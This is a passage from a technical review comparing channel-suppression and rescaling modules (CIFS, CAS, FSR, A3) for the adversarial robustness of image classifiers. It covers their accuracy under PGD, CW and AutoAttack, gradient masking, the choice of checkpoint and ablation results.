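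However, summing two logits weights both classes equally, so a channel that raises one logit and lowers the other can get a low relevance. Suppose one channel has a weight of 2 for cat and −2 for dog, and another has a weight of 1 for both. When the probe selects cat and dog, the channels' relevances are 0 and 2, and softmax makes the second channel's multiplier 7.4 times as large as the first's, even though only the first channel helps to tell a cat from a dog. The mask therefore emphasizes what the two classes have in common and may weaken the channels that later layers need to separate them.

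### Results at the last and best epochs

For the main experiments, Yan and colleagues put CIFS modules in the last two residual blocks, with a linear probe in the last block and a two-layer probe in the one before. They used k = 2 and the softmax mask, and trained ResNet-18 for 120 epochs against PGD-10. As in CAS, the loss combines the final prediction with the auxiliary ones, weighted by β. They set β = 2, which gives the two probes two thirds of the total weight. The module adds little computation, increasing the time per epoch from 166 to 172 seconds.

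The table includes the WRN-28-10 figures from Yan and colleagues' conference slides. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the attacker chose how to weight the parts of the loss.

| Network and dataset | Module | Clean, last epoch, % | PGD-100, last epoch, % | PGD-100, best epoch, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 84.56 | 44.72 | 49.47 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFS | 83.86 | 48.70 | 49.76 |
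| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | None | 87.29 | 47.08 | 54.17 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | CIFS | 85.56 | 51.51 | 52.03 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | None | 93.72 | 45.81 | 47.59 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | CIFS | 93.94 | 47.49 | 48.36 |

At the last epoch, CIFS raised robust accuracy by 3.98 points on ResNet-18 and 4.43 on WRN-28-10, while clean accuracy fell by 0.70 and 1.73 points. Because clean accuracy fell, these gains do not come from classifying more images correctly before the attack, as some of the gains from SE blocks do. On ResNet-18, the share of correctly classified images that survived PGD-100 rose from 52.9% to 58.1%.

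At the best epoch, the gain on ResNet-18 shrinks to 0.29 points, and on WRN-28-10 the CIFS version scores 2.14 points lower than the plain network. Nearly all of the last-epoch gain on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from reduced overfitting. After their best epochs, the plain ResNet-18 lost 4.75 points and the CIFS version lost 1.06. On WRN-28-10, the plain network lost 7.09 points and the CIFS version lost 0.52.

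Yan and colleagues argue that last-epoch comparisons are reasonable because overtrained networks tend to overfit, and they count the smaller drop as a benefit of CIFS. That benefit depends on having no way to choose a checkpoint. Stopping the plain ResNet-18 at its peak gives 49.47%, which is more than CIFS reaches at the end of training, and requires no added module. On WRN-28-10, early stopping beats the final CIFS network by 2.66 points.

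They suggest that CIFS lowers the network's capacity by suppressing redundant channels, which would explain both the reduced overfitting and the lower peak on WRN-28-10. This is plausible, but lower capacity should hurt the smaller ResNet-18 more, and its peak did not fall.

The Fashion-MNIST experiment used a ResNet-10 and a much larger perturbation budget (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). CIFS raised accuracy at the last epoch by 4.51 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.12 under PGD-40. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.84 points.

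The training loss made an even larger difference. With friendly adversarial training, a variant that starts with milder attacks and strengthens them over time, CIFS raised ResNet-18's PGD-100 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.35% to 49.52%. With TRADES, CIFS lowered this accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. The plain network trained with TRADES was about as robust as the CIFS network trained with standard adversarial training.

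The two CIFAR studies of ordinary SE blocks also found a gain with standard adversarial training and a drop with TRADES, but they differed in many other ways. Yan and colleagues changed the training method on the same network, so the dependence on the training loss is much clearer. They offer no explanation for this dependence. One possibility is that using the true label in training gives the clean image and its attacked version similar masks. Their outputs would then look similar during training, and the TRADES penalty on differences between them would have less to correct.

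### Attacks on the probes

Like CAS, CIFS has a potential weakness because its mask depends on an auxiliary prediction, so Yan and colleagues ran the same adaptive attacks against it. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the last epoch, and β is the attacker's weight on the probes.

| Target of the attack | PGD-20, % | CW, % | PGD-100, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 52.64 | 51.32 | 49.94 |
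| Combined loss, β = 2 | 51.23 | 50.28 | 48.79 |
| Combined loss, β = 10 | 51.27 | 50.70 | 48.70 |
| Both probes | 51.45 | 51.08 | 48.82 |
| Earlier probe only | 54.96 | 53.83 | 52.82 |
| Later probe only | 52.30 | 50.92 | 50.03 |

CIFS shows none of the obvious signs of gradient masking that CAS did. Attacking only the final output left CAS with 88% accuracy, but the same attack brings CIFS to within 1.3 points of the lowest PGD-100 figure. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps also strengthens the attack in every row.

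The true robustness could still be lower because, as with CAS, the team chose the worst setting for the whole test set rather than for each image. This may matter more for CIFS, since the settings are almost equally strong and may well fool different images.

These attacks also do not exploit the mask's use of the probe's top two classes. A standard loss on the probe rewards the attacker for moving the true class out of first place, but the attacker has to push it below second place to remove it from the mask. The 71.71% top-two accuracy is weak evidence of how hard this is, because it was measured on a network without CIFS, under an attack that only sought a wrong answer. An attack designed to push the true class out of the probe's top two would be a better test.

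The team also ran a reduced AutoAttack, with only adaptive PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 test images. At the last epoch, CIFS raised accuracy from 44.00% to 46.20% on ResNet-18 and from 47.20% to 49.75% on WRN-28-10, a little over half the gains under PGD-100. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of images alone, assuming that exactly one of the two networks compared, with and without CIFS, is correct on one image in six. On SVHN, the gain was 1.50 points. Gonçalves and colleagues later found that CIFS slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack.

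### Suppression or the extra classifiers

Comparing mask functions tests the hypothesis most directly. Under PGD-20, the plain ResNet-18 had 46.64% accuracy, and CIFS had 49.87% with the sigmoid, 50.38% with softplus and 51.23% with softmax. The sigmoid, which only suppresses NR channels, produced 3.23 of the 4.59 points gained with softmax. The further gains of 0.51 points with softplus and another 0.85 with softmax are small enough for variation between single training runs to matter. With softmax, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 22.3% on cats and from 25.5% to 28.8% on deer.

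Yan and colleagues also checked whether the module suppressed the intended channels, which they had criticized CAS for failing to do. With channels sorted by weight, the plain network's average activations for airplane images exceeded 0.1 in channels 300 to 512. With the sigmoid mask, most averages from the 100th channel on were below 0.05. But with softplus and softmax, most of the final layer's weights also moved close to zero, so the network came to rely on a few channels, some PR and some NR. The gain might come from using fewer channels, regardless of which ones.

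Unlike the plain network, every CIFS network also has two probes, which are extra classifiers trained on the true labels. This supervision could by itself make the late layers' features more robust. Yan and colleagues don't report the control that would test this, a network with the probes and their loss but without the mask. In the equivalent control for CAS, the auxiliary classifier alone made the network less robust.

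Several CIFS ablations also suggest that the probes alone do not explain the gain. Replacing the two-layer probe with a linear one lowered clean accuracy by 2.34 points but left PGD-100 accuracy about the same (49.07% with the linear probe, 48.74% with the two-layer one), so the gain does not depend on a larger probe. With the weight β set to 0.1, the probes had only 9% of the total weight, and clean accuracy fell to 75.22%, but the network still reached 46.28% under PGD-100, 1.56 points more than the plain network. At β = 100, where almost all the training signal went to the probes, accuracy fell to 43.12%, below the plain network. If supervising the probes were enough, more supervision should not have done this much harm, although an extreme β also leaves the final classifier with little training.

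Changing k affects only the mask, not the probes or their loss. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20, except in the clean column.

| k | Clean, % | Probe's prediction, attack on probe, % | Final prediction, attack on probe, % | Final prediction, strongest attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

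With k = 1, the network has the same supervised probes but gains only 0.62 points over the plain one, so the mask matters a great deal. This does not prove that suppressing the right channels is what helps, because with k = 1 the mask also reveals the true class during training, as in CAS. This flaw would explain why the final prediction is no more accurate than the probe's. With k = 2, the mask only narrows the answer to two classes, so the later layers still have to use the features. Removing the flaw could account for much of the difference between k = 1 and k = 2, but not for the advantage over a plain network, which never had it.

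Yan and colleagues take the gap between 48.72% and 54.96% at k = 2 as evidence that the mask "purified" features after an attack fooled the probe. But adversarial examples made for one classifier often fail against another, even without a mask. When the attack also targeted the final output, accuracy was 51.23%.

The effect of module position is harder to interpret. Adding a module only to the last block raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 1.23 points, and adding one only to the block before it raised accuracy by 0.09, but adding both raised it by 4.02. The team suggests that the features improve progressively from one module to the next. They normally set β to the number of modules, so the single-module networks probably had β = 1. This cannot explain the difference, because two modules with β = 1 still reached 48.35%. Each figure may come from a single run, so the size of the interaction is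 uncertain.

The ablations make it unlikely that the extra supervision alone explains the effect, but they do not separate suppressing NR channels from using fewer channels. Yan and colleagues list the lack of an explicit explanation as a limitation, and *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* repeats it. To help separate suppressing NR channels from using fewer channels, a shuffled mask could keep the same multipliers for each pair of classes but assign them to channels in a fixed random order. If that network did as well as CIFS, the relevances would be unnecessary. The comparison would need to include the best checkpoints, where the gain left to explain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is only 0.29 points.

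## CAS and CIFS re-tested with AutoAttack

Yan and colleagues had tested CIFS with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, on 2,000 images. In June 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues published full AutoAttack results for CAS and CIFS, which they compared with their own module, A3. They trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. CAS and CIFS both scored below the plain network in all 18 combinations.

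### One setting, attack by attack

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Brackets show the change from the plain network. The perturbation budget is 8/255. The second-to-last row counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly in every test above that row.

| Test | Plain, % | CAS, % | CIFS, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.04 | 82.45 (−2.59) | 80.62 (−4.42) |
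| FGSM | 56.96 | 56.81 (−0.15) | 57.34 (+0.38) |
| PGD-20 | 49.12 | 50.02 (+0.90) | 51.30 (+2.18) |
| PGD-100 | 47.51 | 48.93 (+1.42) | 49.45 (+1.94) |
| CW, 30 steps | 48.19 | 50.20 (+2.01) | 49.06 (+0.87) |
| Worst of the above, image by image | 46.05 | 46.97 (+0.92) | 47.55 (+1.50) |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 43.40 (−0.88) | 43.65 (−0.63) |

CAS and CIFS both appear to help under PGD and CW, and the gain remains when the weaker attacks are combined. Switching from that combination to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 1.77 points for the plain network, but by 3.57 for CAS and 3.90 for CIFS.

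In this setting, lower clean accuracy accounts for the whole loss. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the plain network still classified 52.1% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 52.6% with CAS and 54.1% with CIFS. But this share was lower than the plain network's in 17 of the 18 settings for CAS and in 15 for CIFS, so lower clean accuracy does not fully explain most of the losses.

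### All 18 settings

The next table shows how much each module changed AutoAttack accuracy, in points. AT stands for standard adversarial training.

| Network and dataset | CAS, AT | CAS, TRADES | CAS, MART | CIFS, AT | CIFS, TRADES | CIFS, MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.88 | −1.86 | −2.13 | −0.63 | −1.59 | −1.82 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | −1.14 | −0.97 | −1.07 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.75 |
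| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | −1.23 | −0.98 | −1.19 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.48 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | −1.56 | −1.72 | −1.24 | −1.59 | −1.37 | −1.35 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | −1.33 | −1.02 | −1.28 | −1.07 | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny ImageNet | −1.43 | −0.79 | −0.68 | −1.70 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The average loss is 1.25 points for CAS and 1.11 for CIFS. Taken alone, some of the smaller losses could be noise, but noise would also produce gains. A module with no effect would lose all 18 of 18 independent comparisons about once in 260,000 tries. The CAS and CIFS results confirm each other less strongly than independent results would, because both modules are compared with the same 18 plain networks.

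The PGD and AutoAttack results conflict most in the setting worked through above, where both modules have their largest PGD-20 gains. In the other settings, no PGD-20 gain exceeds 0.41 points for CAS or 0.55 for CIFS. Over all 18 settings, CAS changed PGD-20 accuracy by an average of −0.06 points and CIFS by +0.24. The modules therefore usually had almost no effect on accuracy under PGD but lowered it by about a point under AutoAttack.

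AutoAttack's extra damage to networks with CAS or CIFS is nearly as consistent as their loss of robust accuracy relative to plain networks. For each module, switching from the combined weaker attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy more with the module than without it in 17 of 18 settings. The exception for both modules is ResNet-18 with MART on CIFAR-100, where the loss was already visible under the weaker attacks.

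### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree

The results in the first table rule out two simple explanations. Too few attack steps can't be the cause, because the gain from CAS grew from 0.90 to 1.42 points when PGD went from 20 to 100 steps. AutoAttack's use of the worst result for each image isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the combination of weaker attacks does the same and still shows a gain.

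One possible cause is that the mask switches abruptly with the auxiliary classifier's prediction, so an attacker cannot learn how to change the mask from the gradient of the final loss. Another is that an attack on the final output ignores the auxiliary classifier. Yan and colleagues moved the target of PGD-20 from the final output to CAS's earlier auxiliary classifier, which cut accuracy from 88% to 45%. For CIFS, changing the target made much less difference. This test cannot separate the two causes, because changing the target both exposes the auxiliary classifier to attack and supplies a gradient for switching the mask.

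For CAS, a poorly chosen attack target could easily hide an accuracy drop as large as the one AutoAttack found. Gonçalves and colleagues do not say which loss their PGD attack used on CAS. They report 50.02% accuracy, far below the 88% that remained under an attack on the final output in the earlier study, so their attack probably included the auxiliary classifier, unless their CAS network behaved very differently. Even then, the result depends on β, the attacker's weight on the auxiliary loss. Yan and colleagues measured CAS accuracy under PGD-20 as 61.36% at β = 0.1, 52.86% at β = 1, 49.76% at β = 2 and 47.04% at β = 100. Going from β = 2 to the most effective target lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, five times the 0.90-point gain in the re-test.

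The same explanation works less well for CIFS, whose accuracy stayed between 51.23% and 51.41% for every β from 0.1 to 100. In the same tests, attacking only the final output overstated its accuracy by 1.41 points, less than the 2.18-point gain in the re-test. Some evidence suggests that the error can be larger. *FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports 54.66% for a CIFS ResNet-18 under PGD-20 with the same budget and step size. The network's clean accuracy of 82.46% matches that of the best checkpoint in the original CIFS study, which suggests that both teams tested the same trained network. That checkpoint had scored 51.94% when the attacker could choose the target. If the choice of target explains the 2.72-point gap, it could account for the whole PGD gain.

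A third possible cause is that the multipliers lead the later layers to produce very large output scores, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Nobody has tested this directly on CAS or CIFS, for example by dividing the scores by a constant and repeating PGD.

The CW results count against scale as the main cause for CAS. CW uses differences between scores, which do not saturate in this way, yet CAS gained more under CW than under PGD. CAS beat the plain network in 15 of the 18 settings under CW but lost to it in all 18 under AutoAttack. Scale remains a more plausible cause for CIFS, because its gain in the first table shrinks from 2.18 points under PGD-20 to 0.87 under CW.

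AutoAttack also differs from PGD in its adaptive step size and its two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. Separate scores for the four attacks would show which of them reveals the modules' weakness, but Gonçalves and colleagues report these scores and their other checks for gradient masking only for A3.

The results in *FACM* make Square Attack an unlikely explanation for CAS's loss of accuracy under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues ran Square Attack separately with a budget of 0.05, larger than 8/255 (about 0.031), and their CAS network kept 65.2% accuracy on 1,000 images. The same network had 42.7% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget. On at least 20% or so of the images, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks must therefore have fooled the network where Square Attack could not.

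AutoAttack normally targets only a network's final output, and PGD failed badly against CAS when it targeted that output, so it is unclear why AutoAttack succeeded. Either its gradient attacks overcome the obstacle that stopped PGD, or the evaluators also gave it access to the auxiliary classifiers. Running each of its four attacks on the final output, on the auxiliary classifiers, and on both would settle the question without any new training.

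### Other AutoAttack results for the two modules

The loss for CAS also appears outside the 2026 comparison. The reduced AutoAttack of Yan and colleagues gave these results at the last epoch:

| Network and dataset | Plain, % | CAS, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.00 | 42.70 | −1.30 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 47.20 | 46.55 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 40.60 | 39.30 | −1.30 |

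Each difference is within about 1.5 standard errors on 2,000 images, but all three have the same sign. They also agree with the 1.3 to 1.8 point losses the team measured on ResNet-18 with iterative attacks on the earlier CAS module.

Yang and colleagues found a much larger loss. They used WRN-16-4, a small wide residual network, trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| Test | TRADES, % | TRADES with CAS, % | Change, points |
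|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.98 | 80.92 | −0.06 |
| PGD-20 | 51.83 | 46.92 | −4.91 |
| CW, maximum norm | 48.54 | 44.44 | −4.10 |
| AutoAttack | 47.2 | 42.7 | −4.5 |
| Square Attack, larger budget | 34.4 | 65.2 | +30.8 |
| NAttack, 200 images | 69 | 80 | +11 |

PGD and AutoAttack both show CAS to be less robust than the plain network here. Clean accuracy is almost unchanged, so it cannot explain the loss. The two black-box attacks make CAS look far more robust than the plain network, so a study that relied on them would have reached the opposite conclusion. The original NAttack results for CAS had the same bias. The 4.5-point loss may still reflect this small network more than CAS in general, because both CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 comparison lost less than 2 points with TRADES. *FACM* also promotes a competing defence.

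The main evidence for CAS comes from its own authors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* reports gains of 0.12 to 1.39 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoints, but the 2026 comparison reports losses on the same network and dataset with all three training methods. With MART, the two studies differ by 3.5 points, which is too much to be ordinary variation between training runs.

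There is less independent evidence on CIFS. *FACM* includes a CIFS result, but without an AutoAttack score or a matching plain ResNet-18 for comparison. The original study used a reduced version of AutoAttack and found gains of 1.5 to 2.55 points, which conflict with the drops reported in 2026. That version omitted FAB, and Yan and colleagues do not specify which loss their adaptive PGD used, so the omitted attacks may be the ones that reveal CIFS's weaknesses. The choice of checkpoint may matter just as much.

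### Reasons for caution about the 2026 comparison

Gonçalves and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own module, A3, was better. They chose its settings through ablations on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but ran CAS and CIFS with the official code and their authors' recommended settings. Those settings came from longer ResNet-18 training schedules of 200 and 120 epochs, compared with 100 in the re-test.

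The re-test may have used poorly tuned CAS networks. CAS lowered clean accuracy in all 18 settings, although the original study had reported gains of 2.3 to 4.8 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint. With standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 with CAS reached only 82.45% clean accuracy in the re-test, compared with almost 87% in both the original study and the study by Yan and colleagues. Poor tuning cannot fully explain CAS's failures, however, because the more accurate CAS network of Yan and colleagues was also less accurate than the plain one under strong attacks.

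The comparison seems unlikely to be biased against competing methods in general, because RiFT, which fine-tunes networks after adversarial training, beat the plain network under AutoAttack in most settings. But the tables do contain errors, almost certainly from copying. For WideResNet-34-10, RiFT's seven figures are identical with TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10, and with standard adversarial training and MART on CIFAR-100. No CAS or CIFS row repeats in this way.

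The paper gives no standard deviations and does not state how many times the team trained each network. The results agree across settings, which largely makes up for these omissions in judging whether the modules lose accuracy, but not in judging how much they lose in any one setting.

It also does not specify whether the results come from the best or the last checkpoint. The plain ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy of 44.28% is close to the 44.00% in the CIFS study, but the CIFS study used a weaker version of AutoAttack at the last epoch, so the match is not good evidence that the networks are equally robust. PGD-20 accuracy is a better comparison. The plain network reached 49.12% in the re-test, between the CIFS study's 46.62% at the last epoch and 50.64% at the best epoch. The re-test could have used a last checkpoint after a shorter schedule with less overfitting, or a slightly weaker best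 checkpoint. For the larger network, the plain baseline of 48.18% is close to the 48.45% that Peng and colleagues measured for WRN-28-10 with standard adversarial training.

The checkpoint matters most for CIFS, because its main benefit in the original study was reduced overfitting. If the 2026 figures come from the best checkpoints, they are compatible with that study, where CIFS gained only 0.29 points on ResNet-18 at the best epoch under PGD-100. A stronger attack could turn such a small gain into a loss. If the figures come from the last checkpoints, they contradict the study, because CIFS failed in the comparison that should favour it. In either case, the figures do not support a gain over a plain network that stops training at its peak.

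## FSR and A3: rescaling features instead of suppressing them

CAS and CIFS shrink the channels that an auxiliary prediction marks as harmful, and both modules lose about a point under AutoAttack. In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue that such activations still contain information about the correct class, so their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), corrects them instead of discarding them. Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), the 2026 module of Gonçalves and colleagues, also keeps every channel but rescales it. Both modules raise ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, FSR by 1.64 points and A3 by 3.00. However, a network trained with A3 keeps most of its gain when A3 is switched off, so the rescaling itself contributes little to the gain.

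### How FSR splits and corrects activations

FSR computes a separate mask value for every position in every channel, whereas SE blocks, CAS and CIFS compute one multiplier per channel. After the last block of ResNet-18, a CIFAR image has 512 channels of 4 × 4 positions, so the mask has 8,192 values instead of 512. The mask can therefore have different values where a channel responds to the object and where the same channel responds to the background.

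*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* argues for scaling individual elements because adversarial examples change only some of the elements within a channel. Its headline result, 82.35% accuracy under CW, is less persuasive because it is close to what adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks reach on clean images. The attack probably failed, as it did against CAS.

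FSR processes a layer's output f in four steps:

1. A small convolutional network, the Separation Net, computes a robustness score r for every activation.
2. A function called Gumbel-Softmax turns each score into a mask value m between 0 and 1.
3. The mask splits the layer into a robust part, f⁺ = m·f, and a non-robust part, f⁻ = (1 − m)·f.
4. A second small network, the Recalibration Net R, computes a correction from f⁻. FSR applies it where the mask is low and adds the parts together again.

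Gumbel-Softmax approximates a yes-or-no choice with a smooth function, so that gradients can pass through it. With two options, the formula simplifies to

m = sigmoid((r + g₁ − g₂)/τ)

where g₁ and g₂ are random numbers and τ is 0.1. During training, the noise makes the network try different masks. At test time, Kim and colleagues fix both numbers at the same value, so they cancel and m = sigmoid(10r). A score of 0.5 gives 0.993 and a score of −0.5 gives 0.007, so most mask values are close to 0 or 1 unless the score is very small.

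Because f⁺ and f⁻ add up to f, the output of the module is

f + (1 − m)·R(f⁻).

FSR therefore leaves the original activations in place and adds a correction to those with low scores. The Recalibration Net, as Kim and colleagues describe it, ends in a ReLU, which would make the correction zero or positive. In that case FSR can't lower an activation and has to counter an attack by strengthening other evidence, the opposite of what CAS and CIFS were designed to do.

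An auxiliary classifier supplies the training signal. It predicts a class from the robust part, from the non-robust part and from the corrected non-robust part, with probabilities p⁺, p⁻ and p̃⁻. The two extra losses are

separation loss = −log p⁺(true class) − log p⁻(likeliest wrong class)

recalibration loss = −log p̃⁻(true class).

The most likely wrong class is the incorrect class with the highest score in the network's final output. The separation loss trains the mask to put evidence for the true class in f⁺ and evidence for that wrong class in f⁻. The recalibration loss then trains the correction to make f⁻ support the true class. Both losses have a weight of 1 and are added to the ordinary adversarial training loss.

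FSR's auxiliary classifier does not affect the output at test time, unlike those in CAS and CIFS, so an attacker cannot use it as a second target. An attack on the final loss also gets a gradient through the whole module because no step in FSR selects a class.

### Results and ablations from Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues put FSR after the last block of ResNet-18 and trained for 100 epochs. The table gives each of their CIFAR-10 results first without FSR, then with it.

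| Training | Clean, % | PGD-20, % | AutoAttack, % | NAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 85.02 → 81.46 | 48.22 → 52.47 | 44.11 → 46.41 | 39.55 → 52.65 |
| TRADES | 86.31 → 84.49 | 50.74 → 52.27 | 46.81 → 48.45 | 43.45 → 50.43 |
| MART | 82.73 → 83.28 | 50.88 → 54.80 | 44.27 → 46.55 | 44.68 → 53.76 |

The AutoAttack gains of 1.64 to 2.30 points are well above the usual noise between runs. In the same study, CAS and CIFS stayed within 0.2 points of the plain network. The benefit looks larger than it is under the black-box attack NAttack, as it did for CAS. With standard adversarial training, FSR gains 13.10 points under NAttack, but NAttack is the weaker attack on the FSR network, leaving it with 52.65% accuracy compared with 46.41% under AutoAttack.

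The 8.57-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from VGG16 trained with TRADES on SVHN and attacked with PGD-20. The gain shrinks to 4.83 points if an image must survive all of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and CW to count as robust. The paper reports no AutoAttack result for SVHN.

Two ablations help show where the CIFAR-10 gain comes from. In the first, Kim and colleagues kept the network trained with the full module but passed only part of the module's output to the next layer. In the second, they trained new networks without one of the two stages. All the figures are for standard adversarial training.

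| Network | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|
| No FSR | 44.11 |
| Full FSR | 46.41 |
| Full FSR in training, only f⁺ at test time | 45.82 |
| Full FSR in training, only f⁻ at test time | 28.39 |
| Full FSR in training, only corrected f⁻ at test time | 44.52 |
| Trained without recalibration | 44.96 |
| Trained without separation | 45.47 |

The mask separates useful activations from less useful ones, since f⁺ alone is far more accurate than f⁻ alone. The correction raises the accuracy of f⁻ by 16 points, as intended. But discarding the corrected part at test time loses only 0.59 of the 2.30 points gained, and the network trained with recalibration but tested without it is still 0.86 points more accurate than the one trained without it. Recalibration therefore seems to help more by shaping what the network learns than by repairing activations during an attack, although each network may come from a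 single run.

Choosing which activations to correct matters less than FSR's name suggests. FSR still gains 1.36 points when it skips separation and corrects the whole feature map. *Supplementary Materials* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) also tests a version that replaces the most likely wrong class in the separation loss with a uniform distribution over classes. Accuracy under the worst of the four weaker attacks fell by only 0.44 points, while clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 85.16%. Anyone who needs both robust and clean accuracy might prefer that version.

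The smoothness of the mask mattered more. When a hard threshold replaced Gumbel-Softmax, AutoAttack accuracy was 44.26%, only 0.15 points above the plain network, while the gain under the worst of the weaker attacks was still 1.40 points. CAS and CIFS, which also switch abruptly between masks, showed the same pattern in the 2026 comparison.

### How A3 rescales channels

A3 returns to one multiplier per channel. Gonçalves and colleagues borrowed the idea from methods that detect images unlike the training data. Those methods enlarge a network's activations by a factor that depends on how much of the total the strongest ones hold. A3 replaces the selection of the strongest activations with a learned mask, and processes a layer's output z as follows:

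1. It averages each channel over its positions and multiplies the vector of averages by a learned C × C matrix, which gives a score v_c for each channel.
2. Gumbel-Softmax turns each score into a mask value, m_c = sigmoid((v_c + g₁ − g₂)/0.1).
3. It adds up the absolute values in each channel to get a magnitude a_c. The sum over all channels is s₁ = Σ a_c, and the sum over the selected ones is s₂ = Σ a_c·m_c.
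4. It computes the factor f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁), which lies between 0 and 1.
5. It gives each channel a scale of f·m_c + (1 − f)·(1 − m_c), or simply f for a selected channel and 1 − f for any other.
6. It multiplies each channel by 1 − scale for the attenuated output and by 1 + scale for the amplified output.

The rest of the network uses the attenuated output at test time. The amplified output appears only in training, as an example of what the network should avoid.

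Suppose a layer has four channels with magnitudes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the mask selects the last two. Then s₁ = 100, s₂ = 30 and f = ln 31 / ln 101 = 0.744. The table uses invented magnitudes.

| Channel | Selected | Magnitude | Scale | Attenuated | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 40 | 0.256 | 29.8 | 50.2 |
| 2 | No | 30 | 0.256 | 22.3 | 37.7 |
| 3 | Yes | 20 | 0.744 | 5.1 | 34.9 |
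| 4 | Yes | 10 | 0.744 | 2.6 | 17.4 |

Attenuation leaves the first two channels with 74% of their magnitude and the selected ones with 26%. If an attack doubles the selected channels to 40 and 20 and the mask stays the same, f rises to ln 61 / ln 131 = 0.843. The selected channels then keep 16% of their magnitude, so the third channel's output rises only from 5.1 to 6.3 although its input has doubled. The design can dampen an attack that raises the selected channels, as long as the attack doesn't also change which channels the mask selects.

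When f is below 0.5, the selected channels shrink less than the others, even though they are called "attenuated". With s₁ = 100, this happens whenever the selected channels have a combined magnitude below about 9. A mask that selected every channel, or none, would make every scale equal to 1 and erase the entire layer. The learned mask therefore has to divide the channels into two groups, but the formula doesn't determine which group should hold the useful ones.

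Attenuation also shrinks every channel by an amount that varies from image to image, which matters when interpreting the results under PGD.

### The ranking and contrastive losses

Gonçalves and colleagues add two terms to the usual adversarial training loss. The first is the ranking loss:

L_rank = max(CE(attenuated, attacked image) − CE(amplified, clean image), 0)

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the true class. The term is zero when the attenuated output has a lower CE on the attacked image than the amplified output has on the clean one. Otherwise, the network can reduce the term by improving the attenuated prediction or by making the amplified one worse.

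The contrastive loss compares three sets of class scores: attenuated scores for the attacked image, attenuated scores for the clean image and amplified scores for the clean image. If P is the cosine similarity between the first two sets and N is the similarity between the first and third, then

L_cl = −log [ exp(P/10) / (exp(P/10) + exp(N/10)) ].

Minimizing L_cl pulls the attacked image's scores towards the clean image's attenuated scores and away from its amplified ones. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so L_cl can vary only between about 0.60 and 0.80. With its weight of 5, it can change the total loss by at most about 1. The ranking loss has a weight of 1.

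In standard adversarial training, a plain network is trained only on attacked images. The A3 network is also trained on clean ones, and its contrastive loss encourages similar outputs for clean and attacked images, much as the TRADES penalty does. The two networks therefore differ in their training objective as well as in the module.

### AutoAttack results and added parameters

Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with FSR and with FTA2C, a successor to FSR that Gao and colleagues published in *Neural Networks* in 2026. Like FSR, FTA2C corrects non-robust features, but it also aligns the features of clean and attacked images more closely. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. The plain network has 11.17 million parameters.

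| Module | AutoAttack, % | Gain, points | Parameters added, millions | Parameters added, % | Computation added, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.28 | – | – | – | – |
| FSR | 45.92 | 1.64 | 1.26 | 11 | 3.6 |
| FTA2C | 45.42 | 1.14 | 10.71 | 96 | 31 |
| A3 | 47.28 | 3.00 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

A3 has the largest gain and the fewest extra parameters. Nearly all of these parameters are in the 512 × 512 matrix that computes the mask. This matrix has 262,144 entries, the same number as the weights in the two layers of an SE block with r = 2.

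None of these comparisons includes a plain network enlarged to the same size. An unmodified WideResNet-34-10 from the same study, which has 46.16 million parameters and reached 48.18%, allows a rough correction. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the parameter count, each doubling adds about 1.9 points. The extra parameters alone would then add less than 0.1 points for A3, about 0.3 for FSR and about 1.8 for FTA2C, which is more than FTA2C gained. Using computation instead of parameters lowers the estimate for FTA2C to 0.4 points. So size can't explain the gain from A3 and explains little of the gain from FSR, but FTA2C may be no better than a plain network of the same size.

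The next table shows the change in AutoAttack accuracy, in points, across all 18 settings.

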